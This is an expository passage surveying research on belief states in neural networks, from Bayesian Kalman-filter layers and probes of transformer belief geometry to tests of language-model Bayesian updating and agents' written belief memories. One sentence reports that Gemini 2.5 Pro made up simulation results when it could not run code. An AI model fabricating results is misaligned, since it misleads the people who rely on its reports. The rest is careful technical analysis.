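*Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon et al., 2026) derives a network's memory update from a Bayesian filter. It starts with a probabilistic model of what the memory should store and how it changes, and Bayesian filtering then determines the update. The main example, the Bayesian Layer, learns associations between keys and values, such as names and telephone numbers. It stores its best estimate of these associations and a matrix describing the uncertainty in that estimate, and updates both with a Kalman filter.

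For example, suppose a layer has to remember one number under one key, and the initial variance and the noise variance are both 1. The first observation moves the estimate 1/2 of the way to the observed value, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4, because the variance of the estimate shrinks each time. If the variance is reset to 1 before every observation, each one moves the estimate 1/2 of the way, which is the same update as a memory trace with λ = 1/2. Dowling and colleagues show that this kind of reset turns their layer into DeltaNet, the network that learned to track shuffled variables. A different starting model gives the updates of several other linear layers.

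In recall tests, the Bayesian Layer handled longer sequences and more similar keys than training had required. But its uncertainty is about associations in the network's own memory. This is a belief in the mathematical sense, and it need not correspond to any state of the outside world.

The Bayesian Layer's uncertainty follows a nonlinear rule. Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026) show in *Kalman Linear Attention* that a Kalman filter can use such a rule and still train quickly. They rewrote the filter's update as a ratio of two linear expressions, (ap + b)/(cp + d), where p measures certainty. Two such updates combine into a third of the same form, so a computer can merge them in pairs, as it does with linear updates. The resulting layer solved shuffling tasks that the linear layers in their comparison could not.

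The filter for the moving tiger also has this form. If R is the odds that the tiger is on the left, accounting for a possible switch changes R to (0.9R + 0.1)/(0.1R + 0.9), and hearing a sound then multiplies the result by a constant. A model can therefore filter exactly and still train fast on this problem, even though no linear update of the log-odds is exact.

*Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Chen, Chang and Mehta, 2026) builds the filter for a hidden Markov model into a network, so gradient descent only has to learn the transition and observation probabilities. An experimenter can then read the network's belief from its memory without a probe.

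## Belief states in networks trained to predict the next symbol

Most sequence models have no built-in filter and learn only to predict the next symbol. The most widely used type, the transformer, doesn't carry a memory state from one step to the next. Researchers have nevertheless found belief states in transformers trained on sequences from simple hidden Markov models, for which the correct beliefs are easy to calculate.

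### Why the next forecast is not enough

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point has to work out which of the three positions comes next. If the first symbol is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer should assign probability 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second symbol is also 1, it must be the random bit, and the observer then knows that the fixed 0 comes next.

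An observer who has seen 0, 1 and one who has seen 1, 0 should both give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1, but for different reasons. The first knows that a random bit comes next, while the second can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. If the next symbol is 0 in both cases, the first observer then knows that the following symbol is 0, and the second knows that it is 1. A predictor that had merged the two histories because their forecasts were the same couldn't tell which of these symbols would follow.

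A predictor can therefore merge two histories safely only if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A recurrent network has to keep all other histories distinct in its memory state, which is its only link to the past. A transformer can reread earlier symbols through an operation called attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, so it might predict well without storing the full belief anywhere. At each position in the sequence, it builds up a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Shai and colleagues expected to find the belief in the residual stream, perhaps spread across several layers, but their theory didn't guarantee it.

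### A fractal in the activity

Their main test process, Mess3, is equivalent to the moving tiger with three doors. At each step, the tiger stays put with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other doors with probability 0.05. It then makes one of three sounds, A, B or C. The sound matches the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and each of the other doors with probability 0.075.

The belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each door. Hearing A moves every possible belief into a smaller triangle towards corner A, and B and C do the same for their corners. After one sound, the belief lies in one of three overlapping triangles, and after two sounds it lies in one of nine smaller ones, and so on. The beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. No reachable belief is at a corner, because even an endless run of A's raises the belief in door A only to 0.989.

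The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten symbols. They then fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the three probabilities in the correct belief. The probe's output reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

Several controls support this result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the network's predictions improved. A probe fitted on 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers randomly reassigned the correct beliefs to different sequences, the best linear map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the probe can't produce a fractal from activity that is unrelated to the beliefs.

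### What the linear fit leaves open

A reader of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the forum post that preceded the paper of the same name, noticed that in Mess3 the next-symbol forecast determines the belief. If b is the belief in door A, the probability that the next sound is A is 0.114 + 0.659b, and the same formula holds for B and C. The forecasts therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs, shrunk by about a third, and any network that predicts well has to compute them. So this experiment can't show that the network stores more than its next-symbol forecast.

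A second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues couldn't recover these beliefs well from any single layer, but could with a probe that read all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the correct ones closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network kept distinctions that its next forecast didn't need. These distinctions were missing from the final layer, which makes sense because that layer only has to produce the forecast.

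This evidence has its own weakness, because a probe with many inputs can more easily fit belief states that the network does not itself represent. The combined layers gave the probe at least 256 numbers, while the process can produce fewer than 1,300 different sequences of up to ten symbols. The paper describes the held-out and shuffled tests only for Mess3.

However, a network can predict perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The paper cites a transformer with hand-chosen weights that does this for the second process, so the linear arrangement in the trained networks is a result of training.

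The study supports the claim that a simple probe can read the belief, but it doesn't establish that the network updates the belief correctly or uses it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the updating. They also told a reader of the post that they hadn't yet tried editing the belief to see whether the forecast changed.

Later work on the mechanism fills part of the gap. A Bayesian filter updates its belief one symbol at a time, while attention adds up contributions from earlier positions all at once. Simplex, a research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, derived the belief that an observer could form using only such sums. In Mess3, each symbol's influence on this restricted belief shrinks by 15% per step, much as in the linear filters of the previous section. After the first attention step, the network's activity matched the restricted belief well, though not perfectly.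 The full belief appeared only after the nonlinear step that follows. A transformer can apparently approximate the result of filtering without updating one symbol at a time.

### Four architectures and three operations

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares networks by their outputs and divides Bayesian prediction into three operations. Accumulation combines evidence about something that stays fixed. Transport carries a belief forward while the state of the world changes at random, as the filter's prediction step does. Binding retrieves a stored item by its content, regardless of its position in the sequence.

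They gave each operation its own task, and used a new problem for every sequence so that the networks couldn't memorise answers:

- For accumulation, the network sees a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one pair at a time. For each new input, all the unused outputs are equally likely. With eight left, the correct uncertainty is 3 bits.
- For transport, it tracks a hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. A header at the start of the sequence supplies the model's probabilities.
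- For binding, it reads 16 pairs of cues and targets, then has to give the right target for a cue.

The researchers tested a transformer, an LSTM, a feedforward network that received the whole sequence at once, and Mamba, a linear recurrent network whose update depends on the input. In the first two tasks, they measured the average difference, in bits, between the entropy of the network's forecast and that of the correct forecast.

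| Network | Accumulation error | Transport error | Binding accuracy | Operations it manages, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% | All three |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% | Accumulation, transport |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% | Accumulation |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | About chance | None |

Mamba did best at transport, but on the binding task it needed 2.5 times as much training as the transformer and still made some mistakes. This is plausible because attention can look up an earlier item directly, while a recurrent network has to store every pair in advance.

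### Are the posteriors exact?

The paper describes its results as the first empirical proof that neural sequence models can realise exact Bayesian posteriors. Its best evidence is a separate transformer, trained specifically for the transport task, which had an error of 0.000075 bits. The transformer in the table was almost the same size, but its error was about 650 times larger. Such accuracy therefore depends on details of the training, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

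Matching entropies can also hide mistakes, since a forecast of 90% A and 10% B has the same entropy as the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions too. On the transport task, they report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Both are small, but they can't both be averages over the same predictions, because Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance to about 0.007 when the average divergence is that low.

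An exact filter would work on sequences of any length. The best transformer, trained on sequences of 20 observations, had an error of 0.000075 bits at that length, 0.0125 at 30 and 0.0288 at 50. The researchers take the smooth rise as strong evidence of a general recursive algorithm. The error at 50 is still small, so the network has learned something that extends beyond its training range, but that error is nearly 400 times the error at 20. It would be fairer to call the network very accurate near the training length than to call it exact.

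It is also unclear how much of the belief the network had to discover, because the paper describes the target in the transport task as the next symbol in one place and as the current state of the hidden Markov model in another. If the target was the current state, the network was trained to output the belief directly.

The researchers specify that their claim is about the function from inputs to outputs. The evidence from inside the networks is weaker. Mamba's final activity formed five clusters, one for each state that could be the most likely, but a linear probe explained only 40% of the variance in the belief's entropy. Removing any layer of the transformer on the matching task raised the error more than tenfold, which shows that every layer matters but doesn't show what each layer does.

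The conclusion about LSTMs needs the most caution. Schwarcz and colleagues' LSTM agents tracked a changing state well, so LSTMs can do more than accumulate evidence. In that task, the LSTM could learn the rules of change during training and store them in its weights. In the transport task, the rules are new each time, so the network has to read them from the header and then multiply its belief by them. The LSTM may have failed at this extra step. Its error was no lower than the feedforward network's, which suggests that it hardly learned the task. Agarwal and colleagues note that their results describe what each architecture achieved under their training procedure and are not absolute limits.

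### States that are not probabilities

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, asked what networks learn when no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states could have produced the data. Some of these processes still have a compact summary of the past, a short vector η. When symbol x arrives, the vector changes by the rule

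$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\Pr(x \mid \eta)},$$

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a fixed matrix for that symbol. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving between states while producing x. The vector η is then the belief, and the rule is the Bayesian filter. In the more general case, the vector and the matrices may contain negative numbers, as long as no sequence of symbols gets a negative probability.

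In the process they call Bloch Walk, two numbers u and v, each between −1 and 1, summarise the past. The probabilities of the four symbols are

$$0.25 + 0.069v,\quad 0.25 - 0.069v,\quad 0.25 + 0.069u,\quad 0.25 - 0.069u.$$

Both numbers, u and v, start at 0. If the first symbol appears, v rises to 0.27, which makes that symbol slightly more likely to appear again. If the third symbol comes next, u rises to 0.27 and v falls to −0.26, so the second symbol is now more likely than the first. An observer needs only u and v to predict the rest of the sequence, but neither is a probability. The researchers call the process "quantum" because the same mathematics describes a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, though the networks are ordinary software.

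The Moon process is "post-quantum", meaning that no finite quantum system could generate it either. It has three symbols, a, b and c. Once an a has occurred, an observer only needs a running total to summarize the past. The total goes up by 1 for each b, down by 0.693 for each c, and back to 0 for each a. It can take infinitely many values, but a network can represent it because networks store numbers rather than discrete states.

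The researchers trained transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks on eight-symbol sequences from four processes, including Mess3. In every case, a linear probe on all the layers recovered the compact vectors, and it did much worse on untrained networks. For the transformers and LSTMs, they also compared the angles between recovered vectors with the angles between the correct ones on Mess3, Bloch Walk and the Moon process, and found an R² of at least 0.99. When they instead used the angles from an alternative model that remembers only the last three symbols, the R² was between 0.36 and 0.56 on Bloch Walk and the Moon process.

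This extends the 2024 result to recurrent networks and shows that what they learn doesn't have to be a probability distribution over a finite set of states. The comparison with the rival model is less informative, because that model uses only the last three symbols and is therefore a weak baseline. In Bloch Walk, as in Mess3, the next-symbol forecast also determines the full summary, so the probe might be reading only the forecast. The fourth process, FRDN, doesn't have this problem, but its summary depends only on how many b's have appeared since the last a. Sequences of up to eight symbols can reach at most 16 different summaries, so a network could provide the information the probe needs just by counting b's.

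### Which belief did the network learn?

These results show that most of the experiments so far rely on an assumption about which model the network learns. The experimenter chooses a model of the world, calculates beliefs over its states and looks for those beliefs in the network. But the network is trained only on the sequences, and more than one model can produce the same sequences.

In the tiger example, the tiger moves with probability 0.1 and makes sounds that are 85% accurate. A second two-state model produces the same sequences of sounds with the same probabilities, but each of its states is a blend of the original two. The first state is 98% "tiger on the left" and 2% "tiger on the right", and the second is the reverse. After a long run of sounds from the left, the original model gives a belief of 0.977 that the tiger is on the left, while the second model gives a belief of 0.997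 in its first state. These beliefs differ in how uncertain they are, but the two models always give the same predictions.

No experiment on a network trained only on the sounds can show which of the two beliefs it represents. Each belief is a linear function of the other, so a linear probe can recover both equally well. Models can also differ more than this, for example if one includes the tiger's age, which has no effect on the sounds. An experimenter who assumed that model would wrongly conclude that a network that predicts the sounds perfectly had learned only part of the belief.

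The probabilities of all possible futures don't depend on the model. Riechers and colleagues argue that the smallest linear description of these probabilities is unique up to a linear change of coordinates, and that networks learn this description. Calling it a belief about the state of the world adds an interpretation, which is easier to justify when the state matters for more than prediction, as it does for an agent that will lose 100 points if it opens the door with the tiger behind it.

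### Beliefs about several sources

A full belief about a realistic world is too large to store, but separate beliefs about its parts need much less space. For example, if two tigers move independently, an observer can store one probability for each tiger instead of one for each of the four combinations of positions. If the first is on the left with probability 0.85 and the second with probability 0.6, both are on the left with probability 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51.

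In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks take advantage of this. They ran three versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, and combined the five outputs at each step into a single symbol with 432 possible values. Nothing in the data indicated that each symbol had five parts. A joint belief about all five sources needs 242 dimensions, but a separate belief about each needs only 10 in total.

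After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activity, close to the 10 predicted for separate beliefs and far from the 135 predicted for a joint one. The beliefs about different sources lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Larger transformers, with more than enough room for the joint belief, gave similar results. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs also matched separate beliefs better than a joint one, but the match was weaker in larger networks.

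The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones, which makes separate beliefs inaccurate. A symbol that looks unlikely for one source is more likely to be noise, so it is weaker evidence about the other four. At every noise level, the networks' activity shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, it later expanded, improving the predictions. Training seems to find separate beliefs first, even when they aren't optimal. As in Mess3, each source's forecast determines its belief, so this study can't distinguish beliefs from forecasts either.

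Mixed sources raise a different problem, because only one of them is active in any sequence. An observer has to infer both which source it is and what state that source is in. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, trained transformers on sequences that each came from one of two versions of Mess3 with different probabilities. If w is the probability that the first source is active, and b₁ and b₂ are the beliefs about each source's state, the full belief is the list

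$$\big(w\,b_1,\; (1-w)\,b_2\big).$$

Each source has its own triangle of beliefs, which grows with evidence for that source and shrinks towards a point with evidence against it. A linear probe recovered the full list of probabilities with an R² of about 0.985 on new sequences, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. This test separates belief from forecast because the belief varies in five dimensions and the next-symbol forecast in only two. The networks were therefore storing information that would affect only predictions beyond the next symbol.

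A network could also represent the same information by storing b₁ and b₂ at full size and w separately, which would take the same number of dimensions. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that the predicted arrangement appeared most clearly when the network's initial weights were small. Whether language models contain similar structures for hidden features of ordinary text remains an open question, according to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

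## Belief updating in language models and their written memory

A large language model learns from ordinary text, where nobody knows the correct belief. The reader of a novel may be unsure who is speaking, but there is no agreed list of possible states and no transition probabilities, so an experimenter can't run a Bayesian filter over the novel and compare the result with the model's activity.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* searched Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or similar shape, as beliefs about a three-state process would. Features that each respond to a different kind of text can also form a triangle, so the paper tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next word better than the best single feature. Five of 13 groups passed at least one version of this test. In one of the five, the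 corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person writing. Pushing that group's activity towards a corner scored 0.419 for changing the model's text as expected, compared with 0.358 for a group of randomly chosen features. These shapes may be beliefs, but nobody can check the probabilities without a correct posterior.

Most researchers test language models on small artificial problems with known answers. They look for beliefs in the model's internal activity, in its answers, or in notes that an agent writes for itself. These three sources can give different results, even for the same model.

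### Beliefs in internal activity

Poker has hidden cards and exact rules. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) trained an 87-million-parameter model on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas hold'em. The model used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and learned to fill in missing parts of the game records.

The researchers first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pair. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a small two-layer network about 98%. But the rank follows directly from the player's cards and the shared ones, so this test involves no uncertainty.

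They then hid every private card except one player's and probed for that player's equity, the estimated chance of winning. The two-layer probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the estimates, which accounts for about 35% of the variance. The probe worked best on the network's earliest layers. This is weak evidence of a belief, because those layers stay close to the input, and a nonlinear probe could itself compute part of the equity from the cards. They report no comparison with an untrained network.

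Equity is also a single number, while the belief covers everything the opponents might hold. Before any shared cards appear, one opponent could have any of 1,225 two-card hands. A large raise should shift the belief towards strong hands, even though the player's own cards haven't changed. A better test would compare situations with the same visible cards but different betting. Kamel and colleagues plan to probe for opponents' likely hands and to edit the belief, but report no results for either.

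*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* tests 12 open language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained on ordinary text, on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer the rules of each process from the sequence itself, and their predictions generally approached the Bayes-optimal ones as the sequence grew. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered the correct beliefs, including a noisy version of the fractal found in small transformers.

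The researchers then swapped activity between sequences, and in later layers the prediction changed to match. In the first three layers, when the process changed slowly and its symbols were noisy, the probe could recover the belief but the swap had no effect. This is probably because later layers still have access to the original symbols. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted less well, the swaps failed completely even though the probe succeeded.

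A predictor that uses only a window of recent symbols matched the models' behaviour and responses to swaps better than the alternatives. The researchers conclude that the models approximate the right prediction from this window rather than running a step-by-step filter. The two methods often make the same predictions, so the difference matters most when old symbols are still informative.

### Beliefs in answers

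An experimenter can also ignore the activity and read the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, compared these probabilities with a filter that gradually forgets. Before each update, it raises the old belief to a power γ between 0 and 1:

$$p_t(\theta) \propto p(x_t \mid \theta)\,\big[p_{t-1}(\theta)\big]^{\gamma}.$$

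With γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bayesian update for something that never changes. As γ approaches 0, only the latest observation counts.

For a coin with a uniform prior, the power multiplies the counts of heads and tails by γ before each new flip. Suppose the coin lands heads ten times and then tails five times. With γ = 1, the predicted probability of heads is 0.92 after the ten heads and 0.65 after the five tails. With γ = 0.8, the ten heads count as 4.5, so the prediction is 0.85. After the five tails, the heads count as 1.5 and the tails as 3.4, so the prediction falls to 0.36. The discounted filter adapts faster if the coin has changed, but it always remains somewhat uncertain about the coin's bias, even after many flips of an unchanged coin.

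Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each with and without instruction tuning, on rolls of a loaded die and on normally distributed numbers. Each sequence had 100 observations, and the die's favoured face or the numbers' mean changed halfway through. The γ that best matched each model's predictions was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and lower for the instruction-tuned versions.

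This doesn't show that the models update badly, because the filter with γ = 1 assumes that the die never changes, and here it did. An ideal observer would also discount old rolls, and would discount them more after a surprise, as Foucault and Meyniel's GRUs did. A single fitted γ can't show whether the language models also discounted more after a surprise. Fitting only the first 50 observations would at least show whether they forget when nothing has changed.

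The researchers also report that the gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error. They attribute the rest to the gap between that filter and the true probabilities. But any learner that starts out ignorant has this second kind of error, so the low percentage is only modest evidence that the models follow the formula.

### Distance from the Bayesian answer

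Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on three types of task:

- In estimation, the model sees 100 flips of a coin and predicts each next flip.
- In prediction, it sees 50 film ratings, works out which of four types of user gave them, and predicts that user's rating of another film.
- In the third type, it also has to allow for how someone presents the evidence. One version asks whether the writer of a post about a quarrel was at fault, and another asks how urgent a patient's symptoms are.

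In the coin task, the models' predictions moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Small models' predictions could also depend on whether the same flips arrived one at a time or all in one prompt, which shouldn't affect a belief.

For the film task, the researchers measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The table reports it on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the Bayesian answer) to 100.

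| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models came closest to the correct belief about the user, but their rating predictions were much further from the Bayesian predictions than the smallest models' were. Some distance is unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distribution of ratings.

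The wording of the prompt may also be partly responsible. The coin prompt asks for a prediction of the next flip, with heads and tails as the options. If a model correctly works out a 75% chance of heads and answers with its best guess, it will choose heads almost every time, so its answer probabilities will look overconfident even though its belief is right. Samanta and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training after the initial text-prediction stage makes models overconfident.

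The third type of task has no exact posterior, but a patient's style of describing symptoms, such as exaggerating them or playing them down, shouldn't change the urgency rating. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80, but they didn't reliably use this to judge urgency. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, the models raised 54% to 95% of "urgent" cases to "emergency".

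*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a more favourable trend. Across five model families, larger models' updates correlated more strongly with those that Bayes' theorem requires. However, correlation ignores scale, so a model whose every update was twice the correct size could still score perfectly. This result is therefore compatible with the overshooting in the coin task.

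### Newer models that can reason and run code

The models in BayesBench date from 2024 and had to answer immediately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models that can write out their reasoning before answering. In the main task, the model has to identify one of eight invented protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt supplies the prior and all the probabilities needed to calculate the posterior.

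Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly, giving the right class on average at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian agent's performance. The three models' remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, the posterior has no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but with no way to run one, it made up the results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its posterior was again nearly correct.

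These models can apply Bayes' rule when someone supplies the probabilities. This doesn't show that their internal activity follows a filter, because the calculation takes place in the written reasoning or in the program. An agent in an unfamiliar world would also have to estimate the probabilities first.

Filbry and colleagues found that the probabilities language models stated often conflicted across conversations. A model might, for example, give a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% than of scoring at least 90%. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half the sets of questions produced a contradiction for almost every model and type of rule. When they asked the questions within one conversation, 10% of sets produced a contradiction for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one set in 30 did for Gemma-4-31B. They recommend that agents keep an explicit record of their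 beliefs from one conversation to the next.

A model's written reasoning can also influence its actions more than the internal activity that a probe reads. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to collect a key and open a door. Giving the model reasoning from a different decision usually shifted its action towards that decision, while editing its activity had little effect. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still tried to move that way. Because the model could see the whole grid, the study concerns how it uses information rather than its beliefs under uncertainty.

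### Beliefs written in words

An agent with a long task can't keep its whole history in the prompt forever. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, replaced the history with a short text that the agent rewrites after every step. If π is the language model, the agent alternates between

$$b_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_t),$$

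with the task instructions included each time. This has the same form as a recurrent network, with a paragraph of text as the memory state. People can read the paragraph without a probe, but nothing forces it to contain the right belief.

The researchers tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models on five tasks, including the word game Wordle and a customer service problem. After 20 steps, the texts were on average 21% to 52% as long as the full histories. Success rates fell by up to 17% for Gemini and by up to 50% and 58% for the DeepSeek models. The agents left out facts, made reasoning errors such as assuming that a code couldn't repeat a digit, and sometimes recorded events that never happened. Without the history, an agent could discover such an error only when a later observation contradicted it. In Twenty Questions, Gemini avoided the problem by copying down every answer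 instead of summarizing them.

Training reduced these errors. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to find a three-character code and rewarded it for writing beliefs that listed exactly the characters still possible in each position. It then made 9.0 wrong attempts per game, compared with 10.8 without this reward and 9.7 for an agent with the full history. It also needed about 40% as much memory as the full-history agent. The lists still hold less information than the full belief. If the code must contain a 7 but not in first place, the lists allow a 7 in the other two positions without recording that one of them must have it.

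A programming task had no exact answer for grading the beliefs, so the researchers rewarded the agent when the model could reconstruct the latest observation from the old and new beliefs. The share of tests its code passed rose from 0.455 to 0.479, below the 0.519 achieved with the full history. Like a prediction objective, this reward can favour details that are irrelevant to the task.

### Beliefs stored as numbers

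Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, wanted to stop agents from turning a guess into a permanent fact. An agent that notes "the service has failed" after a few timeouts may never try the service again, and so never learn that the problem was temporary. Their system stores several candidate conclusions, each with a number p. When new evidence supports a conclusion, the language model rates its strength Δ, and the system updates

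$$p \leftarrow \min\big(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\big).$$

A new conclusion starts with p between 0.7 and 0.9. If new evidence supports a competing conclusion, the system cuts p to 0.25 and archives the old value. When the agent looks something up, it gets the candidate conclusions and the value of p for each.

The system averaged 42.4 on questions about long conversations with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier method. On household tasks in a text world, the agent succeeded 58.7% of the time with the full set of stored experience and 59.9% with half of it, while ReadAgent, an earlier memory system, reached 54.0%. In rooms the agent hadn't seen before, it succeeded 53.8% of the time with the full set, slightly below ReadAgent's 54.5%.

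Replacing the candidates and numbers with single conclusions cut the success rate on the household tasks to 28.7%. That comparison probably exaggerates the value of the numbers, since ReadAgent did much better than 28.7% without them.

### Posterior or score

The numbers in Belief Memory don't behave like posterior probabilities. If one observation supports two incompatible conclusions, each starts at 0.7 or more, so their sum exceeds 1. The update also doesn't account for how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were false. If a timeout is just as likely when a service is busy as when it has failed, it shouldn't favour either explanation. But with Δ = 0.7, two more timeouts would still raise "the service has failed" from 0.7 to 0.91 and then 0.973.

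The order of the evidence also affects the memory, even when it shouldn't. If the tiger is stationary and the language model rates every sound at 0.7, then over the sequence left-left-right, "left" rises to 0.91 and drops to 0.25, while "right" enters at 0.7. After right-left-left, "left" is at 0.91 and "right" at 0.25. The correct belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 in both cases, so after the first sequence the memory wrongly rates "right" as more likely.

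Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the stored values are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. The scores can still be useful for ranking. In the conversation task, the true conclusion came to score highest in 87.7% of cases as evidence accumulated. Such a ranking is enough for an agent that only needs the most likely answer, but an agent deciding whether to open a door in the tiger problem needs calibrated probabilities.

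Designers can also calculate the posterior outside the language model. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), a hand-written rule updates the belief, and the agents receive the result in words. This works only in games simple enough for someone to specify the possible states in advance. Filbry and colleagues' agent wrote its own program to approximate the posterior, but the prompt gave it every probability the program needed.
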